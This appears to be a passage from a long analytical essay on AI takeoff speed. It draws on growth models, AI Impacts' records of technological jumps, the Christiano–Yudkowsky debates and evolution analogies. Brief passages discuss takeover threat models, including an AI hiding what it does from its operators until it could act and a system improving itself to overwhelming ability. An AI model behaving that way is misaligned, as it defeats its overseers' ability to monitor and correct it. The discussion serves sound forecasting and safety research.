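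A single uncertain number can change the whole picture. In a reply to Garfinkel, Christiano supposes that population grew fivefold between year 1 and 1700. If it had grown at that rate ever since 10,000 BC, it would have increased before year 1 by a factor of

5^(10,000 / 1,700) ≈ 13,000

It clearly didn't, so growth must have sped up at some point before industry. But suppose the estimate for year 1 is too low, and population only doubled between then and 1500. The same calculation gives

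2^(10,000 / 1,500) ≈ 100

which is believable without any speed-up at all. Christiano provisionally accepted Garfinkel's view that the data are too poor to show whether growth was speeding up before the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel is confident only that it sped up in the centuries around it.

### A single accelerating curve

The economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 that growth had been speeding up all along. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once someone has had it, so a larger population should grow faster. Roodman fits a more general version of this to world output, in which Y is again output and s and B are constants:

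growth rate = s × Yᴮ

If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, using data from 10,000 BC onwards, so every doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. Each doubling then takes only about two-thirds as long as the one before, and output reaches infinity after a limited time:

years left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

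In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is a little over eight billion. Birth rates began to fall around the world soon after they published.

Roodman's projection, which starts from 2019, gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output. For the formula to give that date, output would have to have been growing about 6.5% a year in 2019, more than twice the actual rate. At today's 2.8%, the formula gives about 65 years. The formula is only approximate, because his full model also includes random shocks, but it shows how much the early date depends on growth that has not happened. Roodman takes the result to mean that the world economy is less stable than it has seemed for two centuries, not that output will become infinite. He thinks the economy could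 surge because of AI or collapse because people exhaust something it depends on.

The curve fits badly in two places. Output in 1820 was surprisingly high for a curve fitted to the earlier data, and since 1960 growth has fallen further and further behind what the curve predicts. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise reports that growth over the last half-century has lagged far behind the long-run trend.

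Christiano prefers a single curve with random variation to Hanson's separate modes. Each mode needs its own size and doubling time, so Hanson has more numbers to adjust, and Christiano thinks a sum of three exponentials fits the data since 1500 terribly. In his reply to Garfinkel's post, Roodman says Hanson has no proper measure of how well the modes fit. Any curve can fit any data if the errors don't have to be random, and the errors in Hanson's model seem to come in waves 500 to 1,500 years long. But Roodman finds it quite plausible that growth speeds up in episodes, partly because radiocarbon studies that Garfinkel collected suggest separate surges as farming intensified in different regions.

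Garfinkel bases his case for a break more on history than on growth curves. Before industrialisation, nearly all energy came from plants and animals, few people could read, and hardly anyone did organised research. Christiano objects that a long list of causes makes a sudden change less likely, because they would all have to arrive together. Garfinkel answers that they did arrive within a few centuries, and that some may have set off others. In one account, growing trade raised English wages, which, along with cheap coal, made labour-saving machines worth inventing.

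Growth may not be exponential even within an era. Economists usually assume that productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by a steady percentage each year. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find strong evidence across countries and periods that it rises by a steady amount instead. A rise of two units a year is 2% growth when productivity is 100, but 1% when it is 200. Philippon's earlier paper, *Additive Growth* (2023), found that the yearly amount itself increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. This looks more like Hanson's picture than Kremer's, because the pace changes at a few particular times, but it splits the industrial era into several smaller steps. As with the 58-year mode, smaller steps in the past give less reason to expect an enormous one next.

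Hanson's modes and Roodman's curve both allow explosive growth, so the choice between them matters more for how it would begin than for whether it could happen. Roodman's single curve suits a gradual takeoff, because growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, while under Hanson's separate modes growth can stay normal for decades and then change within a few years. Christiano concludes from the historical record only that another acceleration may or may not come soon, but he still considers this an important correction to the assumption that the future will resemble the recent past.

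### AI and economic growth in late 2026

AI has had little measurable effect on total output so far. Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) estimates that by the third quarter of 2026 the building of data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. These are increases in the level of output, not in yearly growth. The estimate uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model and assumes that 75% of the extra investment is spent on imports, which do not count towards US output. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023.

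Imports are less of a problem for Hanson's forecast and Christiano's test, because both concern world output, which includes chips made in Taiwan. But US spending on data centres and their equipment is about $840 billion a year, less than 1% of world output.

A new growth mode would also need AI to increase what the economy can produce, while building data centres mostly increases demand. Furman thinks a small gain in productivity has begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Productivity rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. At that rate, it would take 33 years to double. In the third quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but figures for a single quarter vary a lot. *Artificial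 Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI's effect on productivity across the economy still appears small, and that the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI spread.

These figures are only weak evidence against a coming change of growth mode. Hanson gives an example of a new mode in which the economy doubles every 2.3 weeks. In the first year he treats as noticeable, the growth rate rises by 6% of its previous value, and in the year before that by less than 0.4%. If growth is normally 2.8%, those increases are about 0.17 and 0.01 percentage points, too small to distinguish from ordinary economic fluctuations. National statistics could therefore look much as they do now a year before growth took off.

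Small sectors that grow very quickly would give an earlier sign. Carollo and colleagues report that the companies developing AI models have grown extremely fast and already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Christiano gives an example of how such growth could spread, in which the automated part of the economy doubles every year or two. It adds about five percentage points to overall yearly growth by the time it makes up a tenth of the economy, and about ten points a year or two later. He thinks even this would probably be too gradual to count as a fast takeoff by his test. Hanson points out that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down as they run into the limits of the economy around them. AI would have to keep up its pace as it grew, which very few technologies have done.

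## Historical records of engineered technologies

World output adds together thousands of products, so a leap in any one of them barely affects the total. AI Impacts therefore looked at technologies one at a time, from Egyptian pyramids to chess programs, and published its main results in April 2020. If ordinary technologies often improve in sudden jumps far beyond past progress, treating AI as an ordinary technology gives much less reason to expect a gradual takeoff.

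### How the researchers looked for jumps

AI Impacts started from about ninety suggestions of technologies whose progress might have jumped. Many came from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora or responded to a cash reward on the group's website. The researchers found others by searching Google for images of steep graphs. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they kept cases for which they could find data and chose one or more measures of progress for each. For a cotton gin, which removes the seeds from cotton, the measure could be how much cotton a worker cleans in a day or what the cleaning costs. They skipped measures that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, because it is easy to invent one that jumps.

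They measured each jump in years of earlier progress, by the method described at the start. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, uses suspension bridges as an example. The longest span rose from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or about 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by more than 500 metres:

500 / 3.8 − 2 ≈ 130 years

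The researchers counted a jump of at least ten years as "moderate" and one of at least a hundred as "large". They called a jump "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new point plainly broke from it.

The scores subtract the years that have passed, so catching up doesn't count as a jump. If a technology stands still for a century and then makes a century's progress overnight, its score is zero. An AI release that only brought the field back to its old trend would also score zero, even though people could find it very sudden.

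### Ten large jumps

The researchers examined 38 trends in 21 areas and found 88 jumps equal to ten or more years of progress, 39 of them large. The 88 jumps came from 63 events, some of which produced jumps in more than one trend. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

| Year | Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
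| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | Greatest height of a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
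| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | About 130 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | A new ceramic superconductor | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) does not count several famous inventions as clear, large jumps in progress. It reports that penicillin did not suddenly speed up the decline in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling fast. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was probably 10 to 25 years ahead of the earlier trend, but the records are too poor to be sure. The best chess programs improved so steadily between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of trend stands out on the graph. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition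 network, was also only a few years ahead of trend, although the competition record before it was just two years long.

Jumps often came with a lasting change of pace. Progress sped up or slowed down sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, record temperatures for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. A jump in AI would therefore be a reason to expect more fast progress, though not a guarantee. After Egyptian builders broke the height record five times in about a hundred years, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

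### How common are large jumps?

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust jump. That share is probably too high for technologies in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps, though AI Impacts notes that some of its records were short and may have missed earlier jumps. A separate survey of 50 technologies, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found 12 big jumps. If a stricter investigation confirmed a third of them, 4 of the 50 technologies, or 8%, would have a large and robust jump, and the survey says even that may be too high.

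A forecaster can also get very different numbers from the same records. The average trend had a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any given year, or about 1% over a decade. Yet such jumps produced 14% of all the progress in the average trend. The 14% fits the question about AI better, because the forecaster wants to know whether the progress from roughly human ability to far beyond it will come in a single jump, regardless of how many years pass before that progress begins. But the 14% is an average for trends that the researchers suspected of containing jumps, so the figure for ordinary technologies is probably lower.

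Before the collection was complete, AI Impacts put the default chance of a large jump around the arrival of AGI at "quite low". It considered the arguments that AGI would be an exception and found them uncompelling, "but not decisively so". The later results moved Grace slightly toward expecting a jump. She concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, partly because the team kept finding them where it had not been looking.

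### The *Great Eastern* and the choice of measure

The *Great Eastern* was about six times larger by volume than any other ship of its time. The researchers had no long record for ships in general, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares it with the largest warships of the British navy. By an old measure of carrying capacity, these grew from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 tons in 1855, an average of 0.427% a year. Three years later the *Great Eastern* came in at 22,990 tons:

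ln(22,990 / 3,853) / ln(1.00427) − 3 ≈ 416 years

But warships grew faster after 1804 than before. If the average starts in that year, the same calculation gives about 214 years.

The warship record also fits a different kind of curve, on which growth keeps speeding up, much like Roodman's curve for world output. This curve nearly removes the jump. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 years early on it, but no ship in 1858 could have been earlier, because the curve predicts infinitely large ships by about 1869. The curve fits the past well but predicted later ship sizes very poorly, since about forty years passed before anyone built a longer ship.

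The ship was a jump in size but not in usefulness. It never filled its holds, and it lost money for years until its owners sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cable.

Nuclear weapons, which were so far ahead of trend in energy per weight, are a more important example of the same problem. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates what that energy cost, in 2014 dollars. An early bomb cost about $335 million to make and released as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT, which comes to

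$335 million / 20,000 ≈ $16,800 per ton

The same energy from TNT cost about $10,400. If the cost of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that developed nuclear bombs, is spread over the first nine bombs, their price rises to about $111,000 a ton. By 2013 the United States was planning nuclear weapons at a cost of roughly $400 a ton. All these estimates are rough, and the figure for TNT leaves out the cost of the rest of the bomb. They suggest that nuclear explosives were no cheaper than TNT at first but became much cheaper over several decades.

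People may generally get smooth progress in the things they are really trying to improve. AI Impacts separated features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures closer to what the product is for, such as the cotton a worker can clean in a day. The 16 trends in product features had an average of 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 trends had 0.7. The six trends in product performance had no large jumps. Six trends is a small sample, and most of the jumps counted were not robust, but this comparison is the best evidence for the view in the collection.

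### Why useful things tend to improve smoothly

Christiano argues that when many people try to improve the same measure, they quickly find the easy gains, so later improvements are usually small. Large jumps happen mostly where few people have been working, usually because the results weren't worth much.

Christiano also argues that a crude version of a technology nearly always comes before a good one, because the crude version is profitable to build. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, a rival could have raised half as much to train one that merely transformed the world, and would have done so for the six months of enormous profits. The more powerful system would then arrive in a world that its predecessor had already changed. Human evolution was not selecting for technology and involved no investors seeking profit,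 so Christiano doesn't expect AI to repeat the sudden rise of humans.

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers a similar explanation: people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and they find many small ones. But it also notes that only a few years before the bomb, even physicists generally thought it impossible. Nobody could have turned down a cheaper, cruder bomb, because nobody knew a bomb could be built. Smooth progress therefore depends on people knowing what to work on as well as wanting the result.

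Yudkowsky criticized Christiano's argument on 14 September 2021, in an exchange that MIRI (2021), his research institute, published that November. He thought it invalid to infer that a slightly worse technology will have only a slightly smaller effect. One hour before the first nuclear reactor could sustain a chain reaction, it was almost the same machine, but it produced no useful power. No cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin had 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions, and no earlier company with 95% of Amazon's ideas is now worth 10% as much as Amazon.

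The business examples are weaker than they look. Customers prefer the largest shop and the most widely used currency, so a rival can be almost as good and still fail. These examples are evidence that smooth improvements in a product can bring sudden changes in income. That counts against Christiano's use of economic output, but not against his view of how technology itself improves.

Yudkowsky's argument about investment is harder to answer. A slightly worse AI may exist without being impressive enough to persuade a company's board to spend $100 million on a larger one. When the next system is impressive enough, the company spends the money all at once and ability jumps. Some abilities also matter only when they are nearly perfect, so a small improvement in skill can cause a large change in behaviour. As Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed, an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from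 its operators would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, while one that could hide everything might act.

### The Wright Flyer

A week later, Christiano said that he expected AI to develop like computers, aeroplanes, rockets, cars, trains, solar panels or almost anything else, whereas Yudkowsky expected it to develop like nuclear weapons (Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky). Yudkowsky replied that he could just as easily have chosen the Wright Flyer, the first successful powered aeroplane. The Wright brothers had built earlier prototypes, but he denied that these were working aeroplanes that just flew 80% slower.

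Yudkowsky distinguishes the Flyer, an innovation consisting of a single device that either works or doesn't, from the industries Christiano was describing, in which thousands of people make many small improvements. Christiano accepted the distinction and said it supported his view. The Flyer could carry a man a few hundred feet. Engineers had to make it far better before it mattered to anyone else, and by then aviation had become a steadily improving industry. He thinks innovations usually start small like this, and that few people had been working on flight because early aeroplanes were of so little use.

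The transatlantic record supports each of them in part. Grace notes that the Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, which ocean liners reached in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships, but it could not fly nearly that far. Aeroplanes gained speed and range over the next 16 years, and the first to cross without stopping travelled about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Speed and range had both improved gradually, but the record for crossing the Atlantic jumped by centuries' worth of progress because breaking it required both.

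Shipowners could have seen the change coming if they had followed the range of aeroplanes instead of watching only other ships. The same was true of missiles. A missile that is unpowered for most of its flight has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first successful crossing was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. If an AI needs several abilities at once to replace a scientist, the number of scientists it replaces could jump in the same way while each ability improves smoothly.

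### The Manhattan Project

Christiano accepted nuclear weapons as the most sudden example offered, and called them the outer limit of what he found plausible for AI. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project still took years and cost tens of billions in today's dollars. With a few more years and a few tens of billions more, he argued, nuclear weapons would have been a significant but not absurd improvement in destruction per dollar. The estimates of cost per ton are broadly consistent with this.

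He also thought it was no accident that the United States built the atomic bomb first. He estimated that the country accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending, and that the Manhattan Project took a couple of per cent of the American share. He inferred that a comparable jump in AI would probably come from a very large and expensive project, which others would be likely to notice.

Yudkowsky saw this as explaining the bomb away, since almost any event can look like business as usual under a suitable measure, such as destruction per dollar spent by the whole arms industry. He is right that people can choose a measure after the fact. But cost is hardly arbitrary, because a government deciding whether to build bombs or tanks needs to know what destruction costs. Physicists and the people of Hiroshima had good reason to care about energy per bomb instead. A forecaster therefore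 has to say which effects of AI matter before checking how smoothly similar effects have changed in the past.

### AlphaZero

Christiano and Yudkowsky had a measurable case in AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program they mostly called AlphaZero. A year earlier, its predecessor AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Forecasters with good track records had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of winning, and Yudkowsky had not disagreed.

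Christiano worked out how far ahead of trend the later program was. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012:

3,200 / 200 − 5 = 11 years

He subtracted at least two years because the program used more powerful hardware during play, and he thought DeepMind's method of rating programs probably also exaggerated the gap. His estimates during the conversation ranged from five to nine years, and he later settled on about ten, which is roughly where AI Impacts would start to call the jump moderate.

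Christiano attributed the jump in Go to how little investment it had attracted. Individual programmers had written some of the best earlier programs, and then DeepMind used a large team and far more computing power. He expects no such jump in an industry that has already spent trillions of dollars on research. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if companies went from having spent $100 billion in total to spending $1 trillion in a single year.

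His explanation fits the facts, but it is much easier to give in hindsight. Yudkowsky could not have predicted that Go would be the field to break from its trend in 2015, and he didn't recall AI researchers saying a year earlier that professional players would be beaten next. Whether a field is crowded also depends on how it is defined. Few people were working on aeroplanes in 1903, but plenty were working on flight if balloons and airships count. Similarly, AI as a whole can be crowded while hardly anyone is trying the method that turns out to matter. Christiano accepted that his view rules this out. He expects the first extremely powerful AI to be an ordinary example of technology that is already earning enormous sums, not an oddity that others had neglected.

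The failure of one of Christiano's predictions suggests that competition can work slowly. In 2021, Nvidia was selling its graphics chips to AI developers for what he estimated was ten times their cost. He expected rivals to erode that advantage and predicted that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. Nvidia instead became the most valuable company in the world. High profits differ from a jump in performance, but they should have attracted the rivals that, on Christiano's account, keep progress smooth.

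By the end, the two were closer on speed than their examples suggest. Ajeya Cotra, who joined them, recalled Yudkowsky saying that AI might take a couple of years to go from below human ability to above it, which was about what Christiano expected. They differed over what would come first. Christiano imagines asking of each AI system how long it would need to improve itself to overwhelming ability without human help. He guesses that the answer might halve every year. A system that needs two years would then come about 13 years before one that needs two hours:

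2 years = 17,520 hours; log₂(17,520 / 2) ≈ 13

A system that took off more slowly would have finished long before the faster one existed, so a two-hour takeoff could never happen first. Yudkowsky expects that the weaker systems would never take off, and that the time needed would then drop very quickly as systems got stronger. Records of ships and aeroplanes can't settle this, because no ship or aeroplane improved itself. Yudkowsky made much the same point when he told Christiano that he worried about AI because he expected it to be different from coal or nuclear weapons.

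### Fields with a rapidly cheapening input

Ngo objects to comparing AI with technology in general, because AI depends on computing power, which has been getting exponentially cheaper for decades, and most of the technologies in these collections had no such input. He thinks the fair comparison is with fields whose key input was also getting exponentially cheaper. One such field is DNA sequencing, which Christiano had listed among his normal technologies.

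The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked the cost of sequencing a human genome. The cost fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to about $7.1 million in October 2007, halving roughly every 1.6 years. Laboratories then switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once, and by October 2008 the cost was about $340,000. At the old rate, that drop would have taken about seven years, so the field was six years ahead of trend, which is too little for AI Impacts to count as a jump. By October 2011 a genome cost about $7,700, roughly 12 years ahead of the old trend. The decline then slowed.

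On this evidence, a field with an input that is getting cheaper can have a few years of extraordinary progress without any single leap. This is still uncomfortable for gradualists, because someone who carefully extrapolated from the first six years, when progress was already very fast, would have overestimated the 2011 cost by a factor of more than a hundred. DNA sequencing is also only one field, and choosing it because it has something in common with AI relies on a claim about what causes progress.

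Genome sequencing has spread faster than it has changed medicine. Researchers had one nearly complete human genome in 2003, and twenty years later a single British collection held half a million. Yet most patients still receive much the same treatment whatever their genes, because doctors first have to learn what the genes mean, test treatments and persuade hospitals to pay for them.

### AI as normal technology

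Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for the technology class on this gap between having a technique and using it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products, the adoption of those products by people and firms, and the spread of new ways of working across the economy. Each happens at its own pace, so rapid progress in methods need not bring rapid change in the other three.

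Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. For decades, factory owners gained little from replacing a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They also argue that slow adoption slows AI development, because developers learn much of what a system needs by watching people use it in the real world. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they published later in 2025, explains that "normal" does not mean harmless or easy to predict.

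Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project answered them the same year in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group had also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superhuman AI within a few years. Alexander and the group argue that AI is already spreading far faster than earlier technologies, and that doctors, lawyers and programmers have started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. This is a good answer to the claim that adoption has to be slow, though workers who ask chatbots for help have not yet reorganised their workplaces around AI.

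The more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI companies face few of these delays when they use their own models. A hospital may need years to approve a new system, but an AI company can use its latest model in its own research the day it is ready. If AI can do most of that research, its abilities could take off while hospitals, courts and building sites change little. Experiments and computer chips would still limit the pace, but the history of electricity gives little idea of how much.

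In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would probably be at least as important as the internet, and that a secret, rapid increase in AI ability inside one company would be dangerous. They also agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until developers build strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were built and deployed in the near future. They still disagreed mainly about how soon that could happen. So even the leading defenders of the technology class do not claim that it would cover the arrival of strong AGI in the next few years, the case that most worries people who expect a sudden takeoff.

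## Whether training a neural network is more like evolution or engineering

Unlike a shipbuilder, who chooses the parts of a ship, an AI developer chooses a training procedure, which then sets billions of parameters automatically. In this respect training resembles evolution, which produced brains without a designer. But the people who run the procedure are engineers with goals, budgets and some idea of what will work, so AI development also has a lot in common with the history of shipbuilding. Which history fits better depends on the part of AI development in question.

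### Natural selection, gradient descent and AI research

| | Natural selection | Gradient descent | Human AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genes, through random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | All the parameters of one network at once | Code, training data, network size and what counts as an error |
| What guides the change | Which variants leave more offspring | The calculated effect of each parameter on the error | Theory, experiments, judgement and money |
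| Information in one step | About one bit if half the offspring reproduce | Up to millions of bits when learning from text | Anything from one test score to a whole new method |
| What later steps inherit | Genes, but very little of what an animal learns | All the parameters, until developers start a new network | Code, data and published ideas, including those of rivals |
| Does it look ahead? | No | No, it follows the slope at the current point | Yes, though often wrongly |

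The figures for information come from simple arithmetic. In a model without sex, if a fraction f of the offspring go on to reproduce, selection can add at most

log₂(1 / f) bits

in that generation. This is one bit if half of them reproduce and about ten if one in a thousand does. Sex can raise the limit, because it lets selection act on many genes separately.

Gradient descent can take in far more information per step. GPT-3 uses a vocabulary of about 50,000 pieces of text, mostly words and parts of words, so the correct next piece provides up to 16 bits. For most of its training, each step used about 3.2 million of these predictions, or up to 50 million bits. The network could already predict much of the text, so less of that information was new to it, but even a small fraction of 50 million bits is far more than one bit.

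Reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection in this respect. Developers mostly use it after a network has learned from text. The model produces several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the grader only marks each answer right or wrong, a score carries at most one bit of information, even when the answer is thousands of words long.

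Natural selection is slow, but it makes good use of the little information it gets. *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection* (McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues, 2026) treats selection as a learning algorithm and measures how much fitness a lineage loses while adapting. It shows that, given enough time, selection does about as well as any algorithm could on the basic problem populations face.

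The mathematics of natural selection also resembles that of gradient descent. *A finite-population bound on the selection limit* (Stillwell, 2026) describes how selection, in a simple model, changes the proportions of gene variants by half a step up a kind of gradient in average fitness. But selection can only change the proportions of variants that already exist, while gradient descent calculates the effect of changing each parameter without trying every change first.

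Researchers can also accept a setback now for a gain later. Some kept working on neural networks for decades while other methods gave better results. Neither natural selection nor gradient descent can plan such a trade-off. Researchers can also change a design much more drastically. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that a cell copying its DNA makes at most about one lasting error per ten billion base pairs, whereas engineers can replace a whole design at once and borrow parts from competitors. But Vedder writes in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that since GPT-2, researchers have mostly changed the data, the training objectives and the scale, and left the network's basic design alone.

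One can still describe AI research as evolution. The biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for evolution are only that individuals vary, that some variants leave more descendants, and that descendants resemble their parents. AI systems meet these conditions, but so do ordinary technologies such as cars. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) models a population of training recipes in which the more successful recipes become more common. The model describes how good recipes spread, but not how people think of them. Boudry and Friederich therefore consider a process less Darwinian the more it is directed by intelligent planning.

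### Two ways to match biology with AI

People who compare AI with evolution draw the analogy in different ways. One version, which can be called the evolution mapping, matches training to evolution and the trained network to the genome. Byrnes prefers the "genome = code" analogy, which he set out in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) and developed in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*.

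| Biology | Evolution mapping | Genome = code |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Training | Engineers writing and adjusting the program |
| Genome | The trained network | The program code for training |
| Learning in one lifetime | What the network learns while people use it | Training |
| An adult's knowledge and habits | What the network has worked out in use | The trained network |

The size of the human genome supports Byrnes's view. The genome has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds about 750 megabytes. GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, over 400 times as much. A brain has something like 100 trillion connections, far too many for the genome to list the strength of each one. But the genome can specify how a brain grows and learns, much as a training program specifies how a network learns.

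Byrnes argues mostly from how people build things. The Wright brothers studied soaring birds, but they did not try to evolve an aeroplane by testing generations of random designs. People have also written every well-known learning algorithm themselves, even if they let a computer adjust a few settings.

He also explains that automated search works best when a program runs quickly enough to be tested millions of times and is too complicated for people to write. A program that recognises trucks fits both conditions, because it runs in a fraction of a millisecond and has to allow for every shape and colour of truck. Learning algorithms fit neither, since a single run may take weeks on a supercomputer and they rest on a few simple principles. He therefore expected people to keep designing the learning algorithm and to let it work out the details of what it learns.

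Byrnes breaks the analogy with evolution into three claims: an automatic search produces the intelligent system, the search does most of the design, and the system can think without the search running. In 2021, he doubted that all three would hold for advanced AI. In particular, he expected it to need to keep changing its own parameters as it thought. For example, someone who believes that demand falls when prices rise, and then reads that minimum wages don't cause unemployment, has to reconcile the two ideas and build on the result. GPT-3 could make lasting changes of this kind only during training.

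Large language models fit the evolution mapping better than he expected. Gradient descent produces their inner workings, which nobody can fully explain, and a trained model can solve hard problems with its parameters fixed. But people still wrote the learning algorithm. The two mappings describe the same systems at different levels, so neither is right for every question.

### Ev, the designer who comes back

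Byrnes illustrates his mapping with a story in which a demigod called Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to pass on as many genes as possible. She gives them a brain that learns and innate drives to steer it, such as a dislike of pain and a taste for sugar. She tests a few groups in Africa, adjusts the design, and leaves. In 2025 she returns to find ice cream, video games, contraceptive pills and drugs that suppress hunger.

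In the story, nearly all the progress comes after Ev has finished the design. Humans 100,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, so no test of a single human would have shown that humans would one day land on the Moon. Under the evolution mapping, a developer should look for a sudden jump in ability during training. Under Byrnes's mapping, the jump might come after training, once many copies of a system are building on each other's ideas, so tests of a single copy before release could miss it.

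Byrnes also uses the story to answer Pope, who attributes the human rise to a single change that let people keep what they learned. Byrnes argues that if Ev left for another 100,000 years, she would be even more shocked on her second return, because people are still generating ideas, sorting them and building on them. This is a good reason to expect AI progress to continue far past human ability, but a weaker reason to expect it to be sudden, because humans spent most of Ev's first 100,000-year absence hunting and gathering.

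Ev controlled the drives she installed but not what people would later do with them. A taste for sugar led her first humans to ripe fruit, and it leads their descendants to soft drinks. She never managed to make them want to spread their genes. If they did, Byrnes remarks, men would bid their life savings for the chance to donate sperm. Some writers reply that a species of eight billion should please her anyway. Byrnes thinks the question of whether she would be pleased has no answer, because Ev is fictional and readers can give her any goal that fits the story. His point is that she was surprised even though she designed everything herself.

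Unlike Ev, developers can watch their systems instead of leaving them alone for 100,000 years, and they can correct the next version. Byrnes thinks supervision could make a large difference, but he doubts that testing before release is enough, because nobody can test how a system will respond to ideas it hasn't had yet.

### Does AI development waste what its systems learn?

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that the rise of humans depended on an enormous waste that AI development doesn't share, since nearly everything each brain learned was lost when it died. To repeat this, a developer would have to put one learning process inside another, give the inner one billions of times more computing power than the outer one, and leave the inner one unsupervised. Pope compares worrying about this to refusing to trust cars because one manufacturer had used landmines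 as hubcaps.

His evidence comes partly from meta-learning, in which an outer process trains a network so that an inner process can learn new tasks quickly. One well-known method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, used 10 to 40 times more computing power in the inner process than in the outer one, a ratio far below a billion to one. Later researchers got about the same results after removing almost all the inner learning.

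Researchers have also tried neural architecture search, in which a program trains many networks with different designs and keeps the best. Pope says that developers get more from spending nearly all their computing power on a single large network, after using small ones to choose the settings. OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's results from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Pope doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 used as much computing power as the final training run. This is a guess, but even if the tuning used a hundred times as much as the final run, the ratio would be far below a billion.

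Developers do waste something when they train each new model from scratch. But suppose each model uses ten times as much computing power as the last. If a developer could reuse all the earlier work perfectly, it would add only

1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1/9

or about 11%, to what the newest model gets. If each used only four times as much, the gain would be a third. Pope is therefore on firm ground as far as the computing power for training is concerned.

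Kulveit thinks the waste is elsewhere. His example in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* is that GPT-4 kept nothing from one conversation to the next. This looks much more like the loss of learning at death than anything Pope describes in AI.

To estimate this loss roughly, suppose 500 million people each get 1,000 words a day from a model. In a month, the model would write 15 trillion words, more text than Meta used to train its Llama 3 models in 2024. In a year, it would write more than ten times as much text as it had learned from. This is a generous estimate of what it could learn, because most of those words would repeat familiar things. The lost learning could still be very valuable, but the loss is much closer to tenfold than to a billionfold.

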